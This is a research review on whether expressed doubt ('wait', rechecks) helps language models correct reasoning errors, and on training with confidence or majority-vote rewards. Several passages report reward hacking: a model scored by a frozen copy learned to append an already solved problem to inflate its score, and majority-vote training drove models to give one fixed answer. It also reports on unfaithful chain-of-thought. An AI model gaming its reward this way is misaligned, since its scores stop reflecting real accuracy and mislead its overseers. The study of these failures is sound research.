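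Ordinary training can still teach backtracking when memorizing won't work. In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) study a simple model that searches a graph with several long branches. The model chooses its steps without using the target's location, so it can't memorize the right branch. They prove that reinforcement learning with only a final reward and a length penalty teaches it to retreat efficiently from dead ends. Its search time then grows in proportion to the number of branches times their length. A model trained only to imitate the shortest solutions gets no examples of dead ends, and its search time grows exponentially with branch length. Here the length penalty makes backtracking more efficient instead of removing it, because a model that never backtracks can't reach every target.

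Language models probably fall between these cases, since they can memorize some training problems but not all. Zhang and colleagues also designed a training method that samples five candidate answers, treats each as a hypothesis, and gives less weight to those that fit the observed rewards poorly. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 60.3% accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 58.4% using GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 65.1%, compared with 63.5%. The smaller model reflected more often before this training but solved fewer problems, so the benefit apparently came from making exploration more useful rather than more frequent.

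### Errors that raise no alarm

Kim and colleagues' information argument starts from errors like the 53 in the opening example. Such an error may never produce a contradiction, and without one, reactive correction does not start. Writing "Wait, is that right?" changes the text from which the model generates every later token.

To make this precise, they use the entropy of the model's probabilities over possible final answers, given the text so far. Call it H. It differs from token entropy, which in their data fell at similar rates in right and wrong solutions. They make two assumptions:

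1. After the reasoning has gone wrong, ordinary steps add a useful amount of information about the answer only if an overt error appears.
2. Whenever H is above a threshold η, each doubt token lowers it by at least δ, whether or not an overt error has appeared.

Suppose also that the model writes a doubt token with probability at least ρ at every step while H is above η. If H starts at H₀, the stated bound on the expected number of steps to reach η is

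(H₀ − η) / (ρδ).

H falls by at least ρδ per step on average, so the number of steps is at most the total distance H must fall divided by ρδ. With ten equally likely answers, H₀ is 2.303 nats. If η = 0.1, ρ = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 2,200 tokens, and halving ρ doubles it.

The bound needs a small correction because the last doubt token can take H far below η, making the total fall in H larger than H₀ − η. For example, if H₀ is 1, η is 0.9 and a single doubt token takes H to zero, the formula gives a bound of 0.1 steps when the actual number is one. Replacing H₀ − η with H₀ fixes this and raises the bound in the earlier example only to about 2,300.

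### How much the second assumption carries

The proof uses only the second assumption, and its reasoning isn't specific to doubt. If every "therefore" lowered H by at least δ, the same algebra would show that writing "therefore" occasionally is enough. Kim and colleagues support the assumption with an experiment in which inserting doubts turned some failed traces into successful ones, but a benefit on average doesn't establish that every doubt token lowers H by at least δ.

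Other evidence suggests the benefit is very uneven. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) estimated how a small reasoning model's chance of success changed between one self-correction and the next. Even in traces that ended correctly, most changes were small, some were negative, and a few were large gains.

In the theory, how much doubt helps depends on which step the model doubts. Rejecting the first wrong step rules out everything that could follow from it, while rejecting a late step rules out very little. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model finds fault only with steps in the second half until it has ruled them all out. Under the theory's assumptions, its chance of choosing the right first step doesn't improve during the first 1,000 or so attempts. If the model can instead often identify the first wrong step, the number of attempts it needs grows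 only polynomially with the length of the solution.

Models seem to be poor at expressing doubt where it is needed. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports that inserting statements of uncertainty steered four open models away from wrong paths. The models failed to correct themselves mainly because they didn't detect their errors, but even when given the error's location, they solved fewer than 40% of cases.

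A deeper problem is that H measures certainty, not correctness. Suppose the model's beliefs in the opening example develop like this (the probabilities are invented):

| Point in the trace | Probability of 53 | Probability of 47 | H | −ln(probability of 47) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After "which makes 53" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.199 | 3.00 |
| After "Wait, is that right?" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.69 |
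| After the recount | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.098 | 0.02 |

The useful doubt raises H, a case the proof excludes by assuming that H never rises. With η set at 0.2, the first row would also count as finished under the proof, although the model is nearly sure of a wrong answer. The measure in the last column, from *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025), depends on the probability of the true state and falls at both steps. The objective of minimizing H, taken literally, would favour a confidence reward, which can bring entropy to zero by making the model certain of 53.

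### Doubt that stays unwritten

*Beyond Speedup* (2026) explains that a language model stores attention keys and values for every past token at every layer and uses them to produce the next token. An internal sign that 53 is wrong can therefore influence later tokens without appearing in the text. Kim and colleagues overlook this when they call unwritten doubt "informationally inert" on the grounds that each new token depends only on the tokens before it. Writing the doubt down still has an advantage, because a written word is fed back through all the model's layers, whereas a signal that forms in the upper layers is available only to the upper layers at later positions.

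Some evidence suggests that internal signals affect later text. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) pushed a 70-billion-parameter model off topic by altering its activations. The model sometimes interrupted itself with phrases such as "wait, that's not right". Switching off 26 internal features reduced these restarts by 25%, while switching off random features did not. A model with unaltered activations also corrected itself when it had to continue off-topic text, so the text mattered too.

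Models may also repair errors without expressing doubt in their written reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models by inserting errors into the reasoning for simple arithmetic problems. Models from the DeepSeek-R1 family reached the right answer without correcting the error in the trace in 55% to 78% of cases, and corrected it explicitly in fewer than 6%. The paper does not rule out two other explanations for this result. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for silent corrections of models' own errors and found none, except where the model had probably seen the problem in training. Silent repair may therefore be much rarer outside experiments with inserted errors.

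*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studied a model that reasons by passing its internal state repeatedly through the same layers, without writing anything. The model settled on one answer and then changed to another in 32% of cases, and its accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest. This shows that a model can backtrack without words, but this one is designed differently from ordinary reasoning models and was tested on only 260 multiple-choice questions.

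Other results partly support Kim and colleagues. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether its answer was wrong. For one 3-billion-parameter model, the classifier gave a wrong trace a higher error score than a right one about 95% of the time. Yet the model rated its confidence almost as high on wrong traces (4.55 out of 5) as on right ones (4.87). Its activations contained information about its errors that it neither expressed nor acted on. Prompting did little to help the model use this information. Asking it to retry every problem lowered accuracy by three percentage points, and asking it to retry only the ones it had got wrong raised accuracy by one point.

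Kim and colleagues limit their claim to models that reason without outside information. A short program that counts the multiples would return 47 and contradict the 53 in the trace, so the model could correct itself reactively. They suggest that doubt would still help in deciding when to run such a program. If the system always runs it, doubt isn't needed for that either.

### What a penalty on doubt should do

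On the Bayes-adaptive account, a penalty does harm if it stops the model from switching methods when a result looks wrong. "Try A, then B if A fails" is a deterministic rule that can be followed without words of doubt, so it is compatible with both an entropy penalty and a penalty on doubt words. An entropy penalty could still make the model settle on "always A" before it learns the rule. A reward for being certain of the answer is a more direct threat because it pushes the model towards certainty in A before it has tried anything. In either case, training accuracy could stay the same while accuracy on unfamiliar problems falls. On familiar problems, a penalty should do little harm and may help by removing false alarms.

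On the information account, a penalty on doubt words should do the most harm, because it lowers ρ. The model may then reach its length limit before it resolves its uncertainty. This is only a tendency, because a lower ρ raises the formula's upper bound on the time needed, and a higher bound doesn't prove that the model is slower. If the model expresses its doubt in other words, ρ may hardly change. The account makes no clear prediction about an entropy penalty, since a model can write "wait" out of habit with almost no token entropy. Any penalty should matter little where the model gets outside feedback on its errors, for example from automatic tests of its code.

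According to Wolf and colleagues, a model that loses its doubts about correct steps should search faster, but one that loses the doubts that identify the first wrong step should search more slowly, especially on long problems. If each step is right 80% of the time, a fresh attempt at a three-step problem succeeds about half the time, so a model that can't repair its mistakes can often start again. A fresh attempt at a 20-step problem succeeds only about 1% of the time.

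## Studies of finished models: does visible hesitation correct errors?

If written doubt corrects few errors, penalizing it should do little harm. Researchers have counted expressions of doubt in models' traces, and have also added or removed them while a model was answering. In the counts, doubt mostly looks useless or harmful. The experiments gave conflicting results, partly because they used different models and partly because "doubt" covers habits as different as rechecking a finished answer and abandoning a method.

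### Traces that change course

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro made the largest count. They trained three small models with GRPO, saved copies during training, and collected more than a million traces. The problems came from MATH-500 (500 competition mathematics problems), cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled a trace as containing a shift only if a phrase such as "wait" came with a real revision, for example a new method. Unclear cases counted as no shift.

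About 6.3% of the traces contained a shift. For the model studied most, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 2.6% of the traces with a shift ended in a right answer, compared with 16.4% of those without one. But this comparison combines the three tasks, and the model shifted most often on Rush Hour, which it almost never solved. On mathematics alone, 14.4% of the traces with a shift ended in a right answer, compared with 32.7% of those without one.

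Hard problems can cause both shifts and failures, which would produce a gap even if shifting did no harm. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared traces for the same problem, the gap shrank to 8.3 points, so more than half of it came from differences between problems. The rest may not be an effect of shifting either, because two attempts at the same problem can differ from the start, and a model is more likely to change course in an attempt that is already going wrong. Counting shifts and failures doesn't show how that attempt would have ended without the shift.

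Other counts have the same weakness. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) examined two small reasoning models on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition with 30 problems a year in the versions used here. The paper reports that accuracy fell as the number of words like "wait" rose, but also that these words become more common as problems get harder. Kim and colleagues found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote "wait" 75% more often than a related 14-billion-parameter model on the same AIME problems. The number of doubt words therefore depends on how hard a problem is for a particular model. Longer traces also have room for more of these words, so *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) counts them per thousand tokens.

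In d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's models, shifts became neither more common nor more useful as training went on. This is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning reliably teaches self-correction, but the training was modest. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 31% to 35% on MATH-500, and only 2.6% of its mathematics traces contained a shift, so it is a poor test of what hesitation can do. By contrast, Kim and colleagues counted an average of 77 uses of "wait" per solution in a collection written by DeepSeek-R1 and other strong reasoning models.

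d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also tested DeepSeek-R1 itself. About 5% of its mathematics traces contained a shift, and those were right 20% of the time, compared with 54% for the rest. However, their mathematics prompt set a limit of 750 tokens. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, measured 92.5% accuracy for DeepSeek-R1 on the hardest problems in the same benchmark. The low accuracy in the shift study suggests that the model had too little room to reason. Under such a limit, changing course is expensive because the model may run out of tokens before it finishes the new method.

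The people who checked GPT-4o's labels had instructions to ignore small fixes to arithmetic or algebra, so a correction like the one from 53 to 47 in the opening example might not count as a shift. The study is better evidence about changes of strategy than about the repair of small mistakes.

### Doubts before and after the answer

Kim and colleagues looked for successful corrections instead. They used GPT-5 to search traces that ended in a right answer for those in which the model had made a mistake, identified it, and changed its approach. In 4,800 attempts per model, six standard models each produced at most 44 such traces, while four reasoning models each produced between 622 and 755.

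Proactive corrections, which start from doubt alone, made up 22% to 35% of the corrections in the reasoning models. No standard model produced more than nine. Reasoning models therefore sometimes recover from errors without first running into a contradiction. But this count includes only successful traces, so it doesn't measure how often doubt leads to no correction or to replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

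To estimate how often doubt follows an actual error, the researchers sampled 80 more responses from each reasoning model and asked GPT-5 whether the work was wrong just before the model expressed doubt. On average, only 24.4% of the doubts followed wrong work. The figure ranged from 37.3% for a 7-billion-parameter model to 15.8% for one with 14 billion, and in both model families it was lower for the larger model. One possible reason is that larger models make fewer mistakes, so habitual checking more often follows correct work.

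Kang and colleagues, who found that over 90% of moves between successive candidate answers were confirmatory, also compared easy and hard problems. Across eight models, they found more candidates after the first on MATH-500 than on the harder AIME. In *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, doubt words increased with difficulty, but this doesn't necessarily contradict their result because the studies count different things. Kang and colleagues start counting only when the model reaches its first candidate answer, which takes longer on a hard problem, so they leave out any doubts along the way.

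*Oops, Wait* (2026) finds the point in a trace where the probability of the answer jumps, then sorts each "wait" by whether it comes before or after. A "wait" before the jump typically extends or reconsiders the reasoning, while one after it typically introduces a double-check or a summary. Kang and colleagues' result is therefore strong evidence that late double-checks rarely change an answer, but much weaker evidence about doubts that help a model reach its first answer.

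### Adding a doubt

An experiment can avoid the problem of difficulty by adding doubt to some copies of a trace and leaving others alone. Kim and colleagues did this with two standard models, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base:

1. They collected every wrong rollout from eight attempts at each problem in three mathematics benchmarks.
2. They cut each rollout off after 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of its length.
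3. They let the model continue under five conditions. In one they added nothing. In the others they added "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right", the same sentence followed by "Let me reconsider", "Wait, is that correct?" or "Wait, let me double-check".
4. They drew four continuations for each condition and counted how many reached the right answer.

The condition with no added text controls for the effect of resampling alone. All four phrases produced more recoveries than this control. With a doubt added, about 15% of the failed rollouts recovered, but that figure includes some that would have recovered from resampling alone, so the effect of the phrase is smaller.

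Later cuts led to fewer recoveries in every condition, but recoveries fell fastest in the control and were close to zero at the 90% cut. Adding doubt therefore helped most at late cuts, which left most of the faulty reasoning in place. The exact wording made little difference, and a sentence that expressed only uncertainty worked without any instruction to look again.

The experiment is good evidence that a few words of doubt can lead a model to correct an error. It doesn't show that adding doubt improves accuracy overall, because every rollout it tested was already wrong. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly. If adding doubt fixed 15% of its wrong answers, accuracy would rise by six points, but that gain would disappear if it also made 10% of the right answers wrong. The experiment also used models that seldom express doubt, so an extra "wait" may have less effect on a model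 that already writes dozens.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's own intervention included right answers. After each first attempt, they queried the model again with an added cue, "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, a gain of 8.41 points. This average covers all its mathematics traces, including those with low entropy. The second attempt turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones.

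Dividing these counts by the number of wrong and right first answers shows why the results differed between models:

| Model | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers lost | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 23% | 23% | +8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 17% | +6.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 22% | 37% | −4.2 |

The smallest model changed right answers to wrong ones at the same rate as it corrected wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose because about two thirds of its first answers were wrong. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was better at correcting wrong answers while keeping right ones. Llama's accuracy fell on its second attempts.

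A fresh attempt without any cue would, on average, correct as many errors as it introduced. The smallest model corrected twice as many as it introduced, so random variation between attempts doesn't explain its gain. But the researchers didn't run a second query without the cue, and a second attempt might help for reasons unrelated to doubt. This test also differs from doubt within a single trace because the model gets a separate attempt with its own token limit.

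The gain was larger when the first attempt was uncertain. In a slightly larger set of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces, accuracy rose by 15.4 points for the 20% of traces with the highest entropy and by 5.8 points for the rest. Some of this difference may be regression to the mean, since selecting high-entropy attempts also selects unlucky ones. In a regression that controlled for the problem and whether the first answer was right, entropy had almost no relation to success on the second attempt, but a smaller follow-up with three different cues found a strong relation. High entropy may be a useful signal for when to ask a model to reconsider, but the evidence is mixed.

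The model's own shifts didn't become helpful under high entropy. Among the most uncertain mathematics traces, those with a shift were 7.4 points less accurate than those without one. Among the remaining traces, the gap was 22.9 points. After adjustment for the problem, shifts had no clear effect in either direction in the uncertain traces. The model apparently gained from reconsidering when prompted, but did not reliably start a useful reconsideration by itself.

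### Banning the words

Suppressing words that express doubt while the model generates its answer is closer to what a penalty would do. Researchers can lower a word's logit (the score used to compute its probability) until the model almost never writes that word, without changing the model's parameters.

Kim and colleagues banned nine words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", in two versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, which learned to reason by imitating traces from a stronger model. Performance dropped by around 10%. The models sometimes used substitutes, such as "But hold on, let me" for "Wait, let me check" or "It's possible that" for "Maybe", so the drop may understate the value of doubt. It may also overstate that value, because the ban removes every other use of these words and pushes the model towards text it would not normally write.

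Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, banned more words and got a more favourable result. They blocked 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe", "but", "however" and "again", in three reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the ban. AMC 2023 is an easier mathematics competition than AIME.

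| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | 90.0 → 96.0 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 |

Accuracy rose in five cases and fell in four, while traces became 13% to 31% shorter. Most of the changes on AIME are too small to interpret, because five runs on 30 problems give 150 answers and a two-point change is only three answers. But a loss as large as the one Kim and colleagues found would probably have shown up somewhere in the table.

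Any trace that reached 32,768 tokens before finishing counted as wrong, so a ban could raise accuracy just by shortening traces and helping the model finish in time, without improving its reasoning. This is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that the blocked doubts were mistaken.

The ban also did not remove all checking. In one example from Wang, Feng and colleagues, the model still discarded a false solution to an equation and substituted its answer back into the original equations, but it dropped several repeated derivations of the same algebra. When the researchers instead tried to make QwQ-32B skip its reasoning altogether, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 66.7% to 40.0%, which suggests that accuracy depended much more on the reasoning than on the 17 banned words.

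The results were worse outside mathematics. Two models that reason about images lost accuracy on all four image benchmarks, by 0.1 to 7.3 points. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking lost the most, on EMMA-mini, where the ban also shortened its traces by 60%. These losses don't support the general claim that a ban leaves performance intact.

When Wang, Feng and colleagues banned the words in three smaller, distilled Qwen3 models, accuracy fell by more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. On the easier AMC 2023, it fell about as much as it did in the larger model trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that distilled models depend on the form of the traces they imitated, so removing familiar words disrupts the reasoning that follows. This would help explain why Kim and colleagues, who also used distilled models, saw a substantial drop.

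Model size could also be part of the reason, because the distilled Qwen3 models had 4 to 14 billion parameters and the other model had 32 billion. Distillation alone does not make a ban harmful. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) lowered the logits of eight words, including "wait" and "maybe", in a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. It reports "minimal degradation" across five levels of difficulty and about 1,000 fewer tokens per response.

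Many doubts may be redundant because one doubt can set off a chain of others, even if the model has found no new reason for concern. In the same paper, inserting a single "wait" made further uses of the word up to 100 times more likely over the next 20 positions. Removing most of such a chain should do little harm as long as the useful check remains.

Work from 2026 has moved towards removing only some expressions of doubt. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) argues that banning all hesitation words can disrupt reasoning and reduce accuracy. Its method keeps these words and, at each one, tests whether the model already has enough to answer. The paper reports much shorter traces without a loss of performance. A late "wait" is therefore useful as a stopping signal even when the check it introduces is unnecessary.

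*Reflection Steering* (2026) reduces reflection by changing a model's internal activations instead of its words. The method first separates the signals for reflection from those for ordinary reasoning, on the suspicion that they overlap and that suppressing the first would weaken the second. Across three models and two benchmarks, this cut reasoning tokens by 16.9% on average and largely preserved accuracy, with the strongest results in mathematics. The finding fits the view that models reflect more than they need to, but the reduction was mild, so it can't show what would happen if reflection disappeared.

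*Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) points out that the method of suppression also matters. An instruction to use formal language and avoid certain expressions may reshape the whole solution, whereas blocking tokens leaves the prompt unchanged and all other words available. A training penalty could work either way, teaching the model to swap one phrase for another or changing how it approaches a problem.

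### Changing method too soon

Doubt sometimes makes a model abandon a good idea, which Wang, Liu and colleagues call underthinking. On AIME 2024, they found that wrong responses from reasoning models contained an average of 418% more changes of approach than right ones. In one response, the model began with a sound approach, left it after 411 tokens, and used about 7,270 more tokens on 24 other ideas before guessing.

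Frequent switching could also mean that a model has no good idea to pursue. To separate these explanations, the researchers split wrong responses into individual lines of thought and had two other models judge whether each could lead to the correct answer. Over 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one line of thought that passed, but the judges' mistakes could have inflated this figure. In a test of the method, the judges wrongly accepted about 18% of the bad examples. If such mistakes were independent, a response with six bad lines of thought would have about a 70% chance of containing at least one that passed.

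The researchers then discouraged switching while the model was answering. They subtracted a penalty α from the logits of words such as "alternatively", but only during the first β tokens of each new line of thought. They chose α = 3 and β = 600. Subtracting 3 divides a word's odds by about 20, so a word with a 30% chance of coming next would have about a 2% chance.

| Model on AIME 2024 | Accuracy (%) | Switching words per response |
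|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 38.3 → 44.1 | 16.1 → 13.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.4 → 64.1 | 8.2 → 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.8 → 74.8 | 13.8 → 5.7 |

Averaged over 32 attempts per problem, accuracy rose for all three models, least for the strongest. A larger reduction in switching didn't always bring a larger gain. DeepSeek-R1 used less than half as many switching words but gained only one point, while QwQ gained almost six points after a much smaller reduction. The timing of the switches may matter more than their number, or the penalty may help in some other way.

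The penalty did not narrow the range of problems the models could solve. The share solved in at least one of 16 attempts (pass@16) rose from 62.7% to 74.0% for QwQ and stayed at 89.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Discouraging hesitation within each attempt therefore does not necessarily make a correct answer less likely across several attempts, although a penalty applied throughout training could still have that effect.

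This experiment is often more relevant to premature abandonment than to self-correction. The penalty only delays a change of method, and the model can still check its arithmetic or go back a step as long as it doesn't use one of the switching words. *SmartSwitch* (2025) likewise associates hasty switching with wrong answers, but treats the ability to switch as essential when an approach doesn't work. A model that never switched would avoid underthinking but also stay with every bad approach it chose.

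### What one hundred doubts might do

Most doubts can be useless while doubt as a whole is still worth having. Suppose a model expresses doubt once in each of 100 traces. In line with Kim and colleagues' estimate, 24 of the doubts fall on wrong work and 76 on right work. The outcomes below are invented:

| Work before the doubt | What the doubt leads to | Traces | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
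| Right | A recheck that changes nothing | 73 | 73 |
| Right | A change to a wrong answer | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong | No repair | 17 | 0 |
| Wrong | A repair | 7 | 7 |

Of the 100 doubts, 90 don't affect whether the answer is right, three turn a right answer wrong, and seven turn a wrong answer right. Eighty traces end with the right answer, compared with 76 if the doubts were removed and the model had no other way to recover. Each doubt therefore adds 0.04 right answers on average.

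Now suppose that the model is right in 90% of the traces where it expresses no doubt. Traces with doubt would then be ten points less accurate than those without, even though doubt raised their accuracy by four points. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro's data can't rule out this pattern, which is also consistent with Kang and colleagues' finding that most rechecks confirm an existing answer.

The benefit would disappear if four more rechecks of correct work ended in a wrong answer. Small differences of this kind could explain why a prompt to reconsider helped the Qwen models and hurt Llama. On easy problems, nearly all the work is correct before the model expresses doubt, so there are few errors to fix. A ban on hesitation should then look harmless or even helpful, and the harm should appear mainly on harder problems, as it did in the distilled Qwen3 models.

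For a penalty, the marginal value of hesitation, meaning the change in correct answers when a model loses certain doubts and keeps the rest, matters more than its average value. In the example, removing only the 76 doubts about correct work would raise the number of correct answers from 80 to 83. Removing only the 24 doubts about wrong work would lower it to 73, and removing all 100 would lower it to 76.

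Banning hesitation words at answer time gives an estimate close to the last of these totals, though the estimate is less exact if the model rephrases its doubts. A penalty during training could produce any of the three, because the model learns which doubts to drop. Accuracy may rise as traces get shorter if the model drops repetitive double-checks first. But if it stops questioning its early steps and keeps "let me double-check" at the end as a harmless habit, it could sound almost as careful as before while correcting far fewer mistakes.

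## Training on confidence or agreement alone

The effects of pressure towards certainty are easiest to study when a model trains only on a confidence reward or a majority vote, because no reward for correctness counteracts that pressure. The first papers, from 2025, reported large accuracy gains, but longer training runs usually ended in collapse.

### Three rewards and their early successes

For a rollout of T tokens, the confidence reward based on token entropy is

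r = −(1/T) Σₜ Hₜ,

which reaches its maximum of zero when the model is certain of every token. Another reward, self-certainty, measures how far the next-token probabilities are from being equal:

r = −(1/(T|V|)) Σₜ Σᵥ ln(|V| pₜ(v)),

where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The majority-vote reward is simply 1 for rollouts with the group's most common answer and 0 for the rest.

The two confidence rewards differ most when the model is already nearly certain. With a vocabulary of two tokens, moving from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.99 and 0.01 lowers entropy from 0.325 to 0.056 nats and raises self-certainty from 0.51 to 1.61. Moving on to 0.999 and 0.001 lowers entropy by only 0.048 but raises self-certainty by another 1.15. The entropy reward can therefore increase only slightly more, while self-certainty keeps growing as unlikely tokens become less likely. In *No Free Lunch*,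 Zhang and colleagues used the covariance identity to show that self-certainty also lowers policy entropy in the tabular case.

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the entropy reward in a method called RENT, which raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH-500 and from 11.0% to 27.0% on AIME 2024. To measure the effect of better formatting, the researchers also trained the model with a reward only for putting its answer in the required format. That model reached 77.4% and 13.9%, so formatting explains only a small part of these two gains. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the format reward did slightly better than RENT. Except on GSM8K, the researchers tested each model on the same problems it had trained on, though training never used the correct answers.

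They also found that accuracy was most closely related to confidence in the last few tokens of a response, and hardly related to confidence in the early ones. A reward averaged over the whole response still penalizes early uncertainty, including when a model is choosing between two methods.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes Intuitor, a method that rewards a model's self-certainty. Training Qwen2.5-3B with Intuitor on 7,500 mathematics problems raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 54.4% to 61.2%. GRPO reached 63.6%, whether its rewards were based on correct answers or on a vote. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, Intuitor raised accuracy from 9.3% to 15.3%, whereas GRPO with correct answers scored 8.5%.

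Intuitor worked only when the confidence scores came from the model being trained. When a frozen copy of the original model scored the responses instead, the model being trained learned after about 100 updates to add an extra, already solved problem to its response. This raised its score, but its accuracy collapsed.

### Why the first majority wins

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where majority-vote training leads on a single problem. The derivation has three steps:

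1. Each update maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current policy, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones.
2. The best new policy multiplies the probability of each rollout by exp(r/β) and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. Only rollouts with the majority answer earn the reward of 1, so only they gain.

If the majority answer has a share p of the probability, its new share is

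p′ = p·exp(1/β) / (p·exp(1/β) + 1 − p).

Each update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β). With β = 1, a share of 0.40 grows to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. The correct answer doesn't appear in the formula, so the sequence is the same whether the majority is right or wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* had stated the same limit in 2025, with the probability of the model's most likely answer going to 1.

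The calculation assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update reaches its optimum. In practice, a model takes one gradient step and then votes again, so its majority share grows more slowly. The calculation also penalizes each update for moving away from the current policy. If the penalty were measured from the starting policy instead, the share would stop at 0.64. But the penalties in real training are much too weak to limit the share this way. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used a weight of 0.001, at which the best policy multiplies the majority answer's starting odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰.

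*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that taking more votes makes the sampled majority more stable but can't correct a wrong one. If a problem has two possible answers and 40% of rollouts are right, a majority vote over nine rollouts gives the right answer 27% of the time, and a vote over 65 gives it only about 5% of the time.

This kind of training doesn't penalize doubt itself. In He and colleagues' limit, rollouts that reach the majority answer keep their relative probabilities, whether or not they contain a "wait". The effect on self-correction depends on how common it is at the start. Suppose 40% of rollouts in the opening example notice the double count and correct their answer from 53 to 47, while the other 60% stop at 53. With β = 1, the share that correct themselves falls from 40% to 20%, then 8%, then 3%. If 60% had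 noticed the mistake, the share would rise to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. Majority voting therefore makes self-correction more common on problems where most rollouts already manage it and removes it where only a minority do, which is likely on harder problems.

### Rise and fall

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training with a majority-vote reward matched or beat training with correct answers on three competition benchmarks. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Policy entropy also fell faster than it did with correct answers, so the extra drop came from the majority-vote reward, not from reinforcement learning in general.

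They then tuned five rewards separately, varying the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of rollouts. Nearly every setting made the model worse in the end. Even the most stable combination collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. The rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | What happened to the model |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow decline |
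| Self-certainty | Slow decline |
| Negative average token entropy | Repetitive text |
| Average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetitive text |
| Product of the tokens' probabilities | Very short answers |

Some of these failures come from the arithmetic of the reward. If the reward is the product of the token probabilities and every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response earns 0.35 and a 20-token response earns 0.12, so the model can nearly triple its reward by writing half as much. Rewarding low average entropy encourages padding instead. If a model writes 100 tokens at 0.30 nats each and then repeats itself for 300 tokens at 0.01 nats each, its average entropy falls to 0.08 nats without any change in the reasoning. He and colleagues think that correcting the product for length would probably reduce the bias toward short responses. Neither failure is good evidence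 about how certainty itself affects reasoning.

Majority-vote training can eventually make all of a model's answers to a problem agree while the model becomes less certain of each token. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, and on their largest set of problems its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps. The model later collapsed, writing nearly random tokens with very high entropy and then giving the same final answer to almost every problem.

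In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a model trained by majority vote ended up answering 1 to almost every problem. Its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of problems whose answer is 1. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model working on a science problem correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then answered 0, as it did in all its other rollouts. This is an extreme form of premature commitment, because the answer is fixed before the model reads the question. Correcting a mistake in the trace can't help if the final answer no longer depends on the trace.

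### From one problem to many

The derivation by He and colleagues treats each problem separately. To see whether real training behaves this way, they trained a fresh copy of the model on each of 25 MATH-500 problems for 100 rounds. The reward was the average log-probability of the tokens. They compared the model's greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most likely token, before and after training. In 22 cases the answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model generally became more certain of it. Three answers flipped, two from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

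In the two cases that improved, the model's most confident rollout was usually right even though its greedy answer was wrong. A confidence reward can therefore fix an error if the model is most confident in its correct solutions. In the case that got worse, the most confident rollout was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

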